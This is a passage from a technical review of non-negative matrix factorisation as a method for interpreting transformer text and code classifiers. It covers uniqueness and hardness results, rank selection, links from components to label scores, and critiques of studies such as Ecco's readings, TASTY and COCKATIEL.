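The conclusion, read literally, fails when each part has only two positions. Two limbs that can each be up or down give four images and A·P = 4 components. The four limb pictures reproduce every image, but so do the four whole images, with each image as its own component. The theorem with pure tokens and exclusive neurons is therefore safer to rely on.

Text is also unlikely to satisfy the third rule, which requires the components to occur in every permitted combination. The words of a 200-token film review do not vary enough for that. For example, if a component for negation appears only with one for verbs, the data provide no basis for separating them.

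Swimmer breaks the rules in one respect, and the result is instructive. A torso of 12 pixels appears in every image, and faint "ghosts" of it turned up in several of the recovered limbs. The following identity, in which W_k is a column of W and H_k a row of H, explains how this can happen:

$$W_1H_1 + W_2H_2 = (W_1 - \varepsilon W_2)\,H_1 + W_2\,(H_2 + \varepsilon H_1)$$

If component 1 is active on every token where component 2 is active, W_1 − εW_2 stays non-negative for a small enough ε. Component 2 can then include a small multiple of component 1's neuron weights without increasing the error. A group of neurons that fires on every token of a review can appear in the other components in the same way.

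Gillis and Rajkó use this argument to prove a necessary condition for uniqueness. In a unique factorisation, no component's set of active tokens contains all of another's, and the same holds for their sets of neurons. An analyst can quickly check this on the fitted matrices. A factorisation that fails the check is not unique, but one that passes may still not be unique if its rank is above 2.

Donoho and Stodden show that a table without zeros, such as the three-token example, has many different factorisations. Activations from ReLU, or from GELU after clipping, contain zeros, so this result does not apply to them, but zeros alone do not ensure a unique factorisation.

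A weaker sufficient condition dispenses with perfectly pure tokens and exclusive neurons. Each token's weights give a direction in a space with one axis per component. The *sufficiently scattered condition* requires these directions to spread so widely that the cone they span contains

$$\{x \ge 0 : x_1 + \dots + x_r \ge \sqrt{r-1}\,\lVert x \rVert\}$$

which is a round cone touching every face of the non-negative region. (There is a further technical requirement about rotations.) If W and H both meet the condition, the factorisation is unique. Unfortunately, checking the condition is itself computationally intractable in general, and *Bounded Simplex-Structured Matrix Factorization* (2022) considers it unlikely that both factors meet it in practice.

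Another way to get a unique factorisation is to prefer the parts that enclose the data most tightly, as minimum-volume NMF does. *Maximum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2026) explains that only one factor then needs to be sufficiently scattered. In the three-token example, minimum-volume NMF would choose the pure-token factorisation, which is right if the network has two features that sometimes occur alone, but wrong if they always occur together. *Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition* (2025) reports that data only just meeting the basic condition allow no robustness to noise, and that the tolerable noise grows as the data spread more widely. Ecco's objective has no volume term, so these guarantees don't apply to its factorisations.

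Semi-NMF is less constrained than NMF because only the weights must be non-negative, and the parts may take either sign. Donoho and Stodden point out that this always allows infinitely many factorisations, since any cone that contains the data lies inside a larger one. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* narrows the choice by limiting each component to 1% of neurons, but these theorems do not cover that limit.

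Apart from the result on noise, the theorems also assume that WH equals the table exactly. A rank-10 summary of 3,072 neurons is far from exact, so for real activations the theorems are more useful for showing that a factorisation may be ambiguous than for ruling ambiguity out.

### Why the algorithm may miss the best factorisation

Vavasis proved that exact NMF is NP-hard, which means that no algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time unless a widely believed conjecture (P ≠ NP) is false. The proof builds on a small geometric puzzle with precisely two solutions, which stand for "true" and "false" in a logic problem. Written as a table of four tokens and four neurons, the puzzle is

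$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 4 & 2 & 2 \\ 4 & 0 & 2 & 2 \\ 2 & 2 & 1 & 3 \\ 2 & 2 & 3 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

One rank-3 factorisation has the parts (0,1,0,1), (0,1,1,0) and (2,0,1,1). The only other one has the parts (1,0,0,1), (1,0,1,0) and (0,2,1,1). The first token is a mixture of two components in one factorisation and a pure token in the other. Unlike in the three-token example, there are no factorisations between these two, so making small changes to one would never lead to the other. *A universality theorem for nonnegative matrix factorizations* (2016) proves that, for larger tables, the set of factorisations of a single table can be arbitrarily complicated.

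Vavasis's result applies when the number of components can grow with the table. For a fixed rank r, exact NMF has a polynomial-time algorithm, but its running time grows like the number of table entries raised to a power of order r², which is too slow to be useful at rank 10. Finding the best approximate factorisation is harder still. It is easy with one component, but *Strong NP-Hardness of Rank-2 Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Vandaele, 2026) shows that it is NP-hard with two, even for tables of fairly small whole numbers. An AI-generated proof that Colbrook posted in September 2026 also established NP-hardness at rank 2.

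These statements concern the worst case, and the activations from a particular review may well be easy to factorise. But the usual algorithms don't show whether they are. Vandaele notes that these algorithms guarantee at best a stationary point, where no small adjustment lowers the error to first order.

A result can therefore depend on the starting values, either because several factorisations fit equally well or because the run stopped at an inferior one. Ecco fixes the random seed, so repeating a run with the same seed reveals neither problem. Runs with other seeds help to tell the two apart. If two runs reach the same error with different components, the table does not determine the components. If one run has a clearly higher error, it stopped too early or converged to a worse solution, and the analyst should discard it.

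*TASTY* states that NMF solutions are not unique and that repeated runs can give dissimilar results. Agreement between runs is only weak evidence of a unique solution, because runs that start in similar ways may reach the same solution even when others exist. Gillis and Rajkó note that reruns can detect non-uniqueness but cannot, in general, generate every solution.

### Formal methods for choosing the rank

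Raising the rank in NMF can change the existing components as well as add new ones. *Uncovering Latent Patterns in Program-Associated Library Attendance through Background Adjustment* (2026) contrasts this with PCA, where a higher rank keeps the existing components and adds new ones. A group of neurons found at rank 8 of an NMF may have no counterpart at rank 10, so the choice of rank affects which features an analyst reports.

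Since the reconstruction error cannot settle the matter, a natural remedy is to hold some data out and see which rank predicts them best. Holding out whole tokens is not enough. To score a new token, the analyst must first fit its token weights to the very activations that the score is about, and more components usually make that fit better. Owen and Perry (2009), in *Bi-cross-validation of the SVD and the nonnegative matrix factorization*, hold out tokens and neurons together. With the table cut into four blocks,

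$$A = \begin{pmatrix} A_{11} & B \\ C & D \end{pmatrix}$$

the analyst factorises D alone. Block B then gives the token weights of the held-out tokens, and block C gives the neuron weights of the held-out neurons. Their product predicts A₁₁, which played no part in the fit. In simulations, leaving out half the rows and half the columns worked well, while smaller held-out blocks tended to favour too many components and larger ones too few.

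The method cannot support a component that occurs only once. If only one token activates a group of neurons, the other tokens contain no trace of that group, so including the component does not improve the prediction for that token. Owen and Perry regard this as desirable robustness, but it is a limitation for someone explaining a single review, where one unusual word may decide the label.

Stability can also guide the choice of how many components to use. The library study factorised attendance at 92 events with two to seven components. It left out one year's events at a time, compared the error on the missing year and the change in the components, and chose three components. For a classifier, the equivalent would be to leave out whole reviews, since tokens from the same review resemble one another.

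*Rank Selection for Non-negative Matrix Factorization* (2022) tests each rank in turn against simulated data. This is accurate when the true rank is small but requires a lot of computation. In a medical imaging application, *Whole body dynamic PET kernel reconstruction using nonnegative matrix factorization features* (2025) found that no single method gave the best results and combined several into a weighted score.

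He and Gu (2026), in *Automatic Model-Order Selection for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization via Column $\ell_{2,0}$ Regularization*, start with more components than necessary and penalise each one in use, so that redundant components drop out. They prove that the method finds the true rank under certain conditions, one of which is that the total noise is at most a fifth of the smallest non-zero singular value of the noise-free table. This value roughly measures the strength of the table's weakest independent pattern. Ten components fitted to 3,072 neurons usually leave far more unexplained than this limit allows.

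He and Gu have in mind problems such as counting the materials in a satellite image, where a correct number exists. A feed-forward layer may have no correct number of neuron groups. The rank is then more like a choice about the level of detail, and a sensible analyst will report whether the conclusions hold at other ranks.

### Which activations can reach the label

Suppose now that the components are unique and the rank is well chosen. Whether they can affect the label still depends on where in the network they sit. The formulas for a BERT-type classifier confirm the earlier point that, in the final block, only the marker token's activations matter. That block turns the incoming vectors x₁, …, x_n into output vectors y₁, …, y_n in two steps:

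$$u_t = \mathrm{LN}\big(x_t + \mathrm{Attn}_t(x_1, \dots, x_n)\big), \qquad y_t = \mathrm{LN}\big(u_t + \mathrm{FFN}(u_t)\big)$$

LN is the normalisation step, which rescales each token's vector separately. Only the attention term combines different tokens. Token 1 is the marker, and the label probabilities are

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}\big(g(y_1)\,M^{\top}\big)$$

where g stands for any extra layer before the head's weight matrix M. In the BERT code of PaddleNLP, a software library, the extra layer first selects the vector of the first token, then multiplies it by a weight matrix and applies the tanh function. The RoBERTa classification head in MindNLP and the pooling layer of DeBERTa also begin by selecting the first token.

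The final block's feed-forward activations on token t affect only y_t, through FFN(u_t), and y_1 is the only y_t in the formula for p. An analyst could therefore replace the activations on every other token with any values without changing the label probabilities. In a 200-token review, this applies to 199 of the 200 rows of the final layer's table, or about 8% of the entries if the analyst factorises all 12 layers together.

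The argument does not extend to the second-to-last block, because the activations there on token t change the vector x_t that the final attention layer receives, and attention can carry that change to the marker. If the marker's attention weight on that token is close to zero, the effect will usually be small, but not necessarily zero. For classifiers that use the last token instead of the first, the same derivation holds with the last token in place of the marker.

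### From a component to the label scores

The final block's activations on the marker token can affect the label. Component k adds the vector W₁ₖoₖ to the marker, where oₖ is the component's output vector.

With two labels, "positive" and "negative", the probabilities depend only on the difference between the two label scores. If m₊ and m₋ are the corresponding rows of M, and if one leaves out the normalisation and the extra layer for the moment, this difference is

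$$z_+ - z_- = c + \sum_{k=1}^{r} W_{1k}\,(o_k \cdot d), \qquad d = m_+ - m_-$$

The constant c collects everything that does not come from the components, including the part of the activations that the factorisation failed to reconstruct.

So only the part of oₖ along d affects the score difference. If vectors had three numbers instead of 768 and d were (1, −1, 0), a component with token weight 10 and output vector (3, 3, 5) would add a large vector, (30, 30, 50), to the marker but shift the score difference by 30 − 30 = 0. A component with token weight 1 and output vector (1, −1, 0) would shift it by 2. In 768 dimensions, a randomly chosen vector typically has only about 4% of its length along any given direction, so a component is unlikely to point strongly towards a label by chance.

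A component can have no net effect even if its neurons are individually influential. For example, if two neurons always fire together and push equally hard, one towards "positive" and the other towards "negative", their output vectors cancel along d.

The steps left out above also influence how much a component affects the output. Normalisation subtracts the mean of the marker's 768 numbers, so a component that adds the same amount to each of them has no effect. It then divides by their spread, so a large component in an irrelevant direction can weaken the contributions of all the others. The tanh function flattens out for large inputs, where a change in the input can have almost no effect on its output. The reliable way to measure a component's effect in the final block is to subtract W₁ₖHₖ from the marker's activations and recompute the few remaining steps. For earlier blocks, the analyst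 has to rerun the rest of the network.

### What the objective leaves out

The squared error that NMF minimises depends only on A, W and H, not on the label, the head or the output vectors. Swapping the two rows of M would reverse every decision the classifier makes but leave the NMF components unchanged. The labels can still shape the components indirectly, because fine-tuning changes the activations. But the factorisation does not distinguish activations that fine-tuning made useful from those left over from pre-training.

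Squared error also gives more weight to large activations regardless of their effect on the label. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 0.5 on the marker, and each unit of its activation moves the score difference by 4. Reconstructing this activation as zero barely raises the error but removes 2 from the score difference, enough to change many labels. The algorithm will sooner use its components to reconstruct a neuron with an activation of 5, even if that neuron has no effect on the label. The marker's row is also only one of 200 in a typical review, so the algorithm can reconstruct it poorly without adding much to the total error.

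Non-uniqueness makes the link to the label even more ambiguous. Suppose the three rows of the first example are the marker's activations in three reviews, and each unit of activation changes the score difference by +1 for neuron 1, −1 for neuron 2 and 0 for neuron 3. In the mixed-token factorisation, the components in the first review contribute +2 and −1, so the analyst would report evidence on both sides. In the pure-token factorisation, one component contributes +1 and the other contributes nothing, so the evidence seems to point one way. The activations fix the total at +1 in both cases, but they do not determine how to divide it between components.

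## Readings of single texts and programs

Both Alammar's early examples and *TASTY* name components from the dark tokens of a single text.

### Counting, XML and Dostoevsky

Alammar's blog post *Interfaces for Explaining Transformer Language Models* begins with a counting task, in which DistilGPT2, a six-layer generative model, continued counting from the input "1, 2, 3". Alammar factorised the activations of all six layers together at rank 2. One component was active whenever the model produced a number, and the other whenever it produced a comma. Of the 5,449 neurons in the number component (30% of the total), 4,365 also belong to the comma component.

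Even in this simple case, more than one name fits the "number" component. The display colours each generated token by the activations that produced it, which the model computes while reading the previous token. Numbers and commas alternate strictly in this sequence, so the model produces a number every time it has just read a comma. The component may therefore be responding to commas. This particular ambiguity does not arise in a classifier, because a classifier generates no text.

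At rank 5, the number component split into three, covering the start, middle and end of the sequence. These might follow the position in the text or the size of the number, which increase together. Making the model count down from 18 would separate the two explanations.

Alammar next gave DistilGPT2 a page of XML, a format that marks up text with tags in angle brackets, and raised the rank to 10. Separate components were active on new lines, indentation, tag names, the text between tags, the bracket that opens a tag, the bracket and slash that open a closing tag, and the first token of the page. Two more were active on the bracket at the end of a tag, and the post does not explain how they differ. The remaining component has no name.

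For ordinary prose, Alammar used a passage from Dostoevsky's *Notes from Underground* and factorised only layer 0, the first layer, again at rank 10. Three components covered the beginning, middle and end of the passage, one was active on the first token, and one followed commas. The other five matched grammatical categories: pronouns, auxiliary verbs such as "would", linking verbs such as "were", other verbs, and nouns with their adjectives ("vulgar folly"). At rank 18, components for adverbs and word fragments also appeared. At higher ranks, some components responded to a single word, such as "nothing" or "man".

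In these readings, the component for other verbs was also mistakenly active on "suffer" in "sufferings", a word that the model receives in pieces. GPT-2-type models process text from left to right, so the activation at "suffer" could not depend on the ending that makes the word a noun. BERT uses context from both directions and could in principle avoid this error.

Alammar's later paper on Ecco reproduces the Dostoevsky picture, with the cautious reading that the component "seems to correlate with pronouns". The component might instead respond to a few particular words, such as "he" and "him". An experiment in the same paper makes this alternative more plausible. Alammar trained a linear classifier to predict each word's part of speech from the feed-forward activations of pre-trained BERT. At layer 0 its accuracy was 90.5%, but a second classifier, trained on random parts of speech, still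 reached about 81%, which would be hard to do without information about individual words. By layer 11, the gap between the two had grown from 9 points to 36.5. The first feed-forward layer, at least in BERT, evidently holds a lot of information about which word is present. In a passage full of "he" and "him", a component built from such word-specific activity would look the same as a pronoun component.

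In the blog post, Alammar takes the position components as a sign that some neurons track word order, but adds that further work must show whether these neurons respond to the position signal itself or to something the attention layer has added. The Ecco paper leaves out this reservation. A simple check would be to put 150 tokens of unrelated text in front of the passage. A component that tracks position would stay at the same distance from the start of the input, while one that tracks the wording would move with the passage.

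In the Ecco paper, Alammar writes that visualisation helps to build intuitions and that researchers should use it as a starting point for "testable and falsifiable hypotheses". Neither the post nor the paper tests the names it gives to components.

### A classifier of running times

The task in *TASTY* is to predict a program's time complexity, or how its running time grows with input size. A program that looks once at each of n items takes linear time, and one that compares every item with every other takes quadratic time. The seven classes range from constant time to NP-hard, a label for problems with no known efficient solution.

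For training and testing, the team collected 1,410 C++ programs and 1,373 Python programs from GeeksforGeeks, a tutorial website, and added CodeComplex, an existing set of 3,803 Java programs. It fine-tuned each model for 15 passes through the training data, with a linear layer as the classification head, and averaged the results of five runs. The qualitative analysis covers two of the models, CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT. Both were pre-trained on six programming languages, including Java and Python but not C++. GraphCodeBERT also learns from data flow, meaning which variables get their values from which others.

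| Model | Java | C++ | Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 84.68% | 75.60% | 75.92% |
| CodeBERT | 90.54% | 74.46% | 74.10% |
| GraphCodeBERT | 92.08% | 78.29% | 77.89% |

The C++ and Python scores are less impressive than they look, because about 55% of the programs in each set run in linear time, so a classifier that always answered "linear" would be right that often. On these two languages, CodeBERT also did slightly worse than BERT, which was pre-trained only on natural language.

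The team then passed a Java "hello world" program through CodeBERT. At rank 3, one component was active on the markers that open and close the input, one on whitespace such as tabs and new lines, and one on the main body of the code. At rank 8, the components were more specific. Some followed names, parentheses or individual functions, and one followed access modifiers, the keywords that control which other code may use a class or function. It was active on "public class" and "public static". It might respond to access modifiers in general, to the word "public" or to the start of a declaration, but the program is too short to show which. With eight components and only a few dozen tokens, each component covers just a handful of tokens, and almost any handful of code tokens has something in common.

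"Hello world" is also an odd choice for studying this classifier. It runs in constant time and contains no loop, so it lacks the constructs that separate most of the seven classes. The team does not report which class CodeBERT assigned to it.

Earlier layers gave components with more variation and higher weights, while later layers gave smoother curves with lower weights. The difference in weights may mean little, since heights are not comparable between curves. Attention mixes information between tokens at every block, which could explain the smoother curves by making neighbouring tokens more alike in later layers, though the team did not test this.

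The components of earlier and later layers nevertheless seemed to convey the same information. This is awkward if they are meant to explain the classifier, because its later layers are closest to the label and might be expected to contain groups related to running time. The components in those layers still looked like groups of syntax.

Researchers ran a C++ program and a Python program through GraphCodeBERT "trained on Python" and found a component for the opening and closing markers in both. They also matched component 5 of the C++ program with component 2 of the Python program, because both responded to for-loops. The model had seen no C++ in pre-training, so a shared response to loops would be a real generalisation.

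But the different numbers suggest that the team factorised each program separately. If so, the two components are similar only in the tokens they cover, and may consist of different neurons. Comparing their neuron weights would settle this, as would encoding the C++ program with the components from the Python one. Recent studies of larger generative models compare the neurons themselves. *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (2025) searches Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B for neurons that respond to a single programming language, and for feed-forward layers that represent code the same way in every language. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models*, by Kargaran, Liu and colleagues, analyses neuron activations for 11 programming languages.

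### Which layer the pictures show

*TASTY* gives conflicting descriptions of which activations the team factorised. The abstract refers to activations of the classification head. The analysis section mentions "the FFNN layers" (the feed-forward layers) but then equates them with the head. The caption of the "hello world" picture refers to activations across all layers.

The components almost certainly come from the feed-forward layers inside the transformer rather than from the head. The team describes the head as a single linear layer, so it has no earlier and later layers to compare. A head that produces one set of scores per program also cannot produce a curve along the tokens. The team follows Alammar's method, and if it used Ecco itself, the software would have loaded the model without its head.

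The head is one step away from the label, so a reader of the abstract could easily conclude that the pictures show the part of the network that makes the decision. Components from all layers lack this direct connection, and in the final block most tokens' activations may not reach the label at all.

The team fine-tuned separate models to predict running time and memory use, but does not specify which kind it factorised. It also does not state whether "trained on Python" refers to fine-tuning. The phrase appears under the heading "Pre-Training Language", but GraphCodeBERT was pre-trained on six languages, so the phrase probably refers to fine-tuning on the Python programs.

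### Whether the components explain the labels

*TASTY* concludes from NMF that language models can identify constructs such as for-loops, access modifiers and individual functions. This is reasonable in a weak sense, because the activations on a for-loop resemble one another and differ from those on other code. But the team did not link any component to a predicted label, so the analysis does not show that the classifier uses loops to judge running time.

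Such a link is plausible for loops, since earlier running-time classifiers used hand-built features such as the number of loops and their nesting depth. Nesting depth is harder to capture. Two loops over n items take linear time if one follows the other, but quadratic time if one is inside the other. A component that is equally active on every for-loop would not distinguish the two programs, so the classifier would have to get information about nesting from elsewhere. Running both programs through the model and comparing the token weights would be an easy first test.

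GraphCodeBERT's accuracy on individual classes gives further reason for doubt:

| Running time | C++ programs in the dataset | Accuracy on C++ | Python programs in the dataset | Accuracy on Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 33 | 0% | 35 | 8.5% |
| Logarithmic | 26 | 36.0% | 25 | 28.0% |
| Linear | 787 | 89.5% | 750 | 91.0% |
| n log n | 127 | 68.0% | 121 | 66.6% |
| Quadratic | 374 | 80.0% | 381 | 75.8% |
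| Cubic | 35 | 20.0% | 36 | 17.1% |
| NP-hard | 28 | 0% | 25 | 0% |

The model classified none of the constant-time C++ programs correctly. If it detected loops and used them to predict complexity, programs that need no loop over their input should be among the easiest to classify. The rarity of constant-time programs does not fully explain this failure, because the model did much better on logarithmic programs, which are even rarer. A GraphCodeBERT model trained on Python classified only 8.5% of constant-time Python programs correctly. This result is perhaps more relevant, because the for-loop components come from such a model.

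Two facts weaken this argument. The 0% comes from about seven test programs in each of the five runs, a fifth of the 33. The scraped programs also include code that calls the main function on test inputs, and this code may contain loops. A classifier that responded to every loop could then mistake a constant-time program for a linear one, and a picture of a for-loop component would not reveal that the model was using the wrong loops.

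The team also tested whether classifiers fine-tuned on the Java programs could classify programs in other languages. GraphCodeBERT classified 23.96% of the Python programs and 18.22% of the C++ programs correctly, compared with 14.28% for random guessing among seven classes. BERT did better, with 29.13% and 23.54%, even though it had no pre-training on code. The team concluded that existing models generalise poorly to another language on this task.

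These weak transfer scores seem at odds with the for-loop components that looked alike in C++ and Python. If a model represents loops in the same way in both languages and uses them to judge running time, its judgements should transfer better. However, the components come from a model trained on Python and the transfer scores from models trained on Java, so the contrast is only suggestive. The Java programs also came from a different source, and the team had removed unused code from them, so part of the drop may reflect the change of dataset. The paper does not report how well the Python-trained GraphCodeBERT classifies C++ programs. High accuracy would support a shared loop component, while low accuracy would suggest that the similarity had little to do with the task.

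### First names and a multiple-choice classifier

*TASTY* appears to be the only published study that applies Alammar's NMF method to a fine-tuned classifier and credits Ecco. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have followed it. In *Examining the Causal Effect of First Names on Language Models*, Jeoung, Diesner and Kilicoglu (2023) did something very similar without naming Ecco. They fine-tuned GPT-2, BERT and RoBERTa to choose among three answers to questions about everyday social situations. In one, a person goes for a routine checkup, is told to rest, and must decide what to do next. The right answer should not depend on the person's name.

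The team inserted the 200 most frequent and the 200 least frequent first names from US records into the same questions. After fine-tuning, rare names did not significantly change the models' accuracy, but they slightly reduced agreement, or how often two names from the same list lead to the same answer. In GPT-2, agreement was 1.3% higher in relative terms for frequent names than for rare ones. This part of the study is a controlled experiment, since only the names and the matching pronouns change.

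Jeoung and colleagues applied NMF to the feed-forward activations of the fine-tuned GPT-2 and showed the components for four frequent names (Mary, Elizabeth, James, Robert) and four rare ones (Andrine, Leuven, Navajo, Windfield). The tokenizer splits each rare name into two or more pieces, and these pieces activated different components from the frequent names. The researchers say this difference may be related to the divergence in predictions but does not explain it.

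Their caution is justified, because the rare names in these examples are also the ones split into several tokens. Alammar's rank-18 factorisation of the Dostoevsky passage had components for word fragments, though no rare names were involved. The difference between "Mary" and "Andrine" may therefore be only the difference between a whole word and a fragment. Rare names that are single tokens would be a useful control.

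Here, too, it is not entirely clear which values went into the NMF. The text refers to the activations of feed-forward neurons, but the algorithm in the appendix, read literally, records the output of each whole feed-forward layer. That output contains many negative numbers, so applying NMF would have required clipping them or adjusting them in some other way.

Even so, the study came closer than *TASTY* to connecting components with decisions. The team had the model's answers for all 400 names, so it could have computed components for each and checked whether the names with unusual components were the ones that changed the answer. A strong correlation would not have proved that the components caused the change, but the lack of one would have made that explanation much less likely.

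### From a name to a test

If the factorisation reconstructs the activations for a single text well, the neurons with large weights in a component do fire together on that text's dark tokens. Naming the component goes further, because it involves a claim about texts the analyst has not looked at. People are also good at finding patterns, and Geva and colleagues' annotators found some even in random vectors.

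An analyst can test a component's name by writing down what it predicts. Suppose a component seems to respond to for-loops. If it responds to loops in general, it should also be active on while-loops. If it responds to the word "for", it should be active when that word appears in a comment. The analyst can hold the neuron weights fixed, compute token weights for new programs that contain both while-loops and comments with the word "for", and check which prediction holds.

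Looking for tokens that the component misses is just as important. Readers can easily see that most of the dark tokens are pronouns, but it is much harder to notice that half the pronouns in the passage are pale. An analyst could count both in a few minutes for a passage as short as Dostoevsky's, but neither of Alammar's publications reports such counts.

*Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models* (2025) builds a check of this kind into its method. It finds concepts in models of code with a different technique, latent concept analysis, and tests whether they stay stable when an edit changes a program's text but not its meaning. It also combines the concepts with estimates of each token's importance to the prediction. In a user study on identifying programming languages, these combined explanations scored 37 percentage points higher for human-centred explainability than token importance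 alone.

Readings of single texts are still common. *Layer-Wise Evolution of Representations in Fine-Tuned Transformers* (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on BERT's hidden states, the vectors passed between blocks, and plotted the activations of three features on selected sentences. It plotted them for both the pre-trained and the fine-tuned model, a comparison missing from *TASTY*. But the three features were those whose activations varied most between samples, and a feature can vary a lot without affecting the label. Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025) note that explanations of sentence classifiers based on sparse autoencoders have not been studied extensively.

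*NPEFF* applies a non-negative factorisation to Fisher matrices, rather than to token activations as Alammar does. These matrices describe how sensitive the predicted label probabilities are to small changes in the model's parameters, so the components are based on the model's predictions. Researchers can check a component by perturbing the parameters tied to it and seeing which predictions change.

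A reading of an ordinary NMF of activations is most useful when it reveals something unexpected. For example, many of the GeeksforGeeks programs contain a comment line naming the contributor. If a component were strongly active on that line, an analyst might suspect that the classifier had learned which contributors tend to write which kinds of program. The picture alone could not confirm this, but the analyst could delete the line and run the classifier again to see whether the label depends on it.

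## Intervention experiments on fine-tuned text classifiers

Besides deleting text, an analyst can remove a component from the activations and let the later layers compute the label scores from what is left. If the scores change, those layers were using information the component carried.

*COCKATIEL* (Jourdan, Picard and colleagues, 2023) used NMF in intervention experiments on RoBERTa fine-tuned to judge reviews. It adapted a method developed for image classifiers in *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022). COCKATIEL's components come from the classification head, so its results may not hold for the feed-forward layers inside the transformer blocks.

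### Factorising the head

RoBERTa's head has an extra layer between the marker token's final vector and the output weights. The usual tanh in that layer can give negative values, so the team added a ReLU after the layer's weight matrix and factorised the ReLU's output. The table A has one row per text excerpt and one column for each of the head's 768 hidden neurons.

This choice of layer has real advantages. Every row of the table can affect the label, whereas in the final block's feed-forward layer only the marker token's row can. The ReLU leaves no negative activations to clip. And if only the output matrix follows the ReLU, component k contributes exactly

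$$W_{tk}\,(H_k \cdot m_y)$$

to the score of label y on excerpt t, where m_y is that label's row of output weights. No attention or normalisation comes in between to complicate the effect.

The disadvantage is that most of the network cannot be observed directly. Each row represents an excerpt rather than a token, and the feed-forward neurons appear only through their combined effect on the marker's final vector. A head component for boring films would therefore not show which neurons in which block responded to the word "tedious".

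The decision is also nearly complete by this point. Fel and colleagues warn that image classifiers increasingly merge inputs of the same class as they approach the output, which blends different concepts. To address this, they take the 10% of image crops on which an unclear component is strongest and factorise those again at an earlier layer, a step that COCKATIEL omits.

Adding a ReLU also changes the classifier. For film reviews, the team used a RoBERTa model already fine-tuned on that task, and the paper does not state whether the ReLU was present during training. Inserting it afterwards would set to zero many hidden values that the model had learned to use. As with clipping, counting the changed labels would show how much this matters.

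### From excerpts to ranked components

The analyst picks a class, such as "positive", and collects texts that the classifier gives that label. The method cuts these texts into excerpts, runs each excerpt through the model and applies NMF to the resulting activations. An excerpt can be a whole text, a sentence of at least six words or a clause. Each class has its own factorisation, so the components for "positive" have no counterparts among those for "negative".

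Selecting texts by the predicted label keeps the classifier's mistakes in the data. In one of Fel and colleagues' examples, an image network classified a photograph of an astronaut on the moon as a shovel. The two most influential components corresponded to dirt and ski pants, which people often wear when shovelling snow.

Cutting inputs into pieces is easier to justify for images than for text. Fel and colleagues point out that image classifiers often train on cropped pictures, but RoBERTa learned from whole reviews, so an isolated sentence is a less familiar input. A favourable review may also contain a sentence like "The ending drags", so a component of the "positive" class may represent criticism.

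The second step ranks the components by their influence on the class score. The method multiplies each component's weight by its own random factor between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations and recomputes the score. If s_k is the factor for component k and Y is the resulting score, the *total Sobol index* of component k is

$$S_k = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{s_{\sim k}}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{s_k}(Y \mid s_{\sim k})\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

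where s_{∼k} stands for all the factors except s_k. The numerator holds the other factors fixed, measures how much Y varies with s_k alone, and averages this variance over many settings of the others. Jourdan (2024), whose thesis *L'équité dans le traitement automatique des langues* restates the method, specifies that Y is the score before softmax.

Suppose three components affect the score of a review as follows:

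$$Y = b + 3s_1 + 2s_2 - s_3$$

A factor spread evenly between 0 and 1 has a variance of 1/12, so the components contribute variances of 9/12, 4/12 and 1/12. Dividing by their sum gives indices of 0.64, 0.29 and 0.07. The third component lowers the score, but its index is positive because variance does not depend on the direction of the effect. A high index therefore shows that a component matters to the class, but the analyst still has to check whether it raises or lowers the score.

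The index also includes interactions between components. If Y were s₁s₂, each component would have a total index of 4/7, with 3/7 from its individual effect and 1/7 from the interaction. The two indices add up to more than 1 because both include the interaction.

If nothing non-linear follows the ReLU in COCKATIEL's head, interactions cannot arise. For a single excerpt, the index is then the component's squared contribution divided by the sum of all the squared contributions, and no random factors are needed. Jourdan and colleagues instead use a general estimator, which averages half the squared difference between the scores of paired runs that differ only in s_k. The extra computation would be useful in earlier layers, where the path to the label is non-linear.

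The last step identifies which words in an excerpt contribute to a component. The method keeps the neuron weights fixed, removes one word or clause, and recomputes the component's weight. The more the weight falls, the darker the display shades that word or clause. The Sobol index separately tests the component's effect on the label.

The paper's formula fits each component to the excerpt separately, which can mislead when components share neurons. With the parts (1,0,1) and (0,1,1) from the earlier three-token example, fitting both together to an excerpt with activations (1,0,1) gives weights of 1 and 0. Fitting the second part alone gives it a weight of ½, because it shares the third neuron with the first. The display could then colour words for a component whose weight is 0 in the joint fit. Fel and colleagues avoid this by fitting all the components together.

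On film reviews, three components per class accounted for most of the importance. The team named the "positive" components "favourite film", "technically good or interesting film", and "good comedy or family film", and the "negative" ones "worst film", "middling film", and "boring or stupid film". Several of these names nearly restate the label, as one might expect so near the output.

Jourdan and colleagues also tried a simpler recurrent network and found only one important component per class, which covered positive or negative language in general. They take this as confirmation that RoBERTa's representation is richer. But they used 20 components for RoBERTa and 5 for the recurrent network, which may explain part of the difference.

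### Comparison with human annotations

The team used beer reviews to check whether people would recognise the components. It fine-tuned RoBERTa to predict whether a beer's overall rating was above 3, then compared the components with 994 reviews in which people had marked the sentences about appearance, aroma, palate and taste. The classifier had no access to these annotations.

The main competitor was ConRAT, which Antognini and Faltings (2021), in *Rationalization through Concepts*, designed to explain its own predictions. ConRAT selects several chunks of a review and bases its prediction on those chunks alone. Like COCKATIEL's classifier, it learned only from the overall rating. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision (how much of the selected text carries the right annotation) with recall (how much of the annotated text the method selects):

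| Aspect | ConRAT, l = 20 | COCKATIEL, l = 20 | ConRAT, l = 10 | COCKATIEL, l = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 55.3 | 69.4 | 34.8 | 59.7 |
| Aroma | 33.6 | 37.7 | 22.7 | 38.9 |
| Palate | 32.3 | 32.4 | 17.3 | 32.5 |
| Taste | 42.4 | 48.4 | 20.3 | 50.9 |
| Average | 40.9 | 47.0 | 23.8 | 45.5 |

For COCKATIEL, l is the number of components, whereas for ConRAT and the other baselines it is the length in words of each selected chunk, which Antognini and Faltings fix in advance. COCKATIEL appears to lead by 6 points at l = 20 and by almost 22 at l = 10, but the l = 10 result compares a ten-component factorisation with ten-word chunks.

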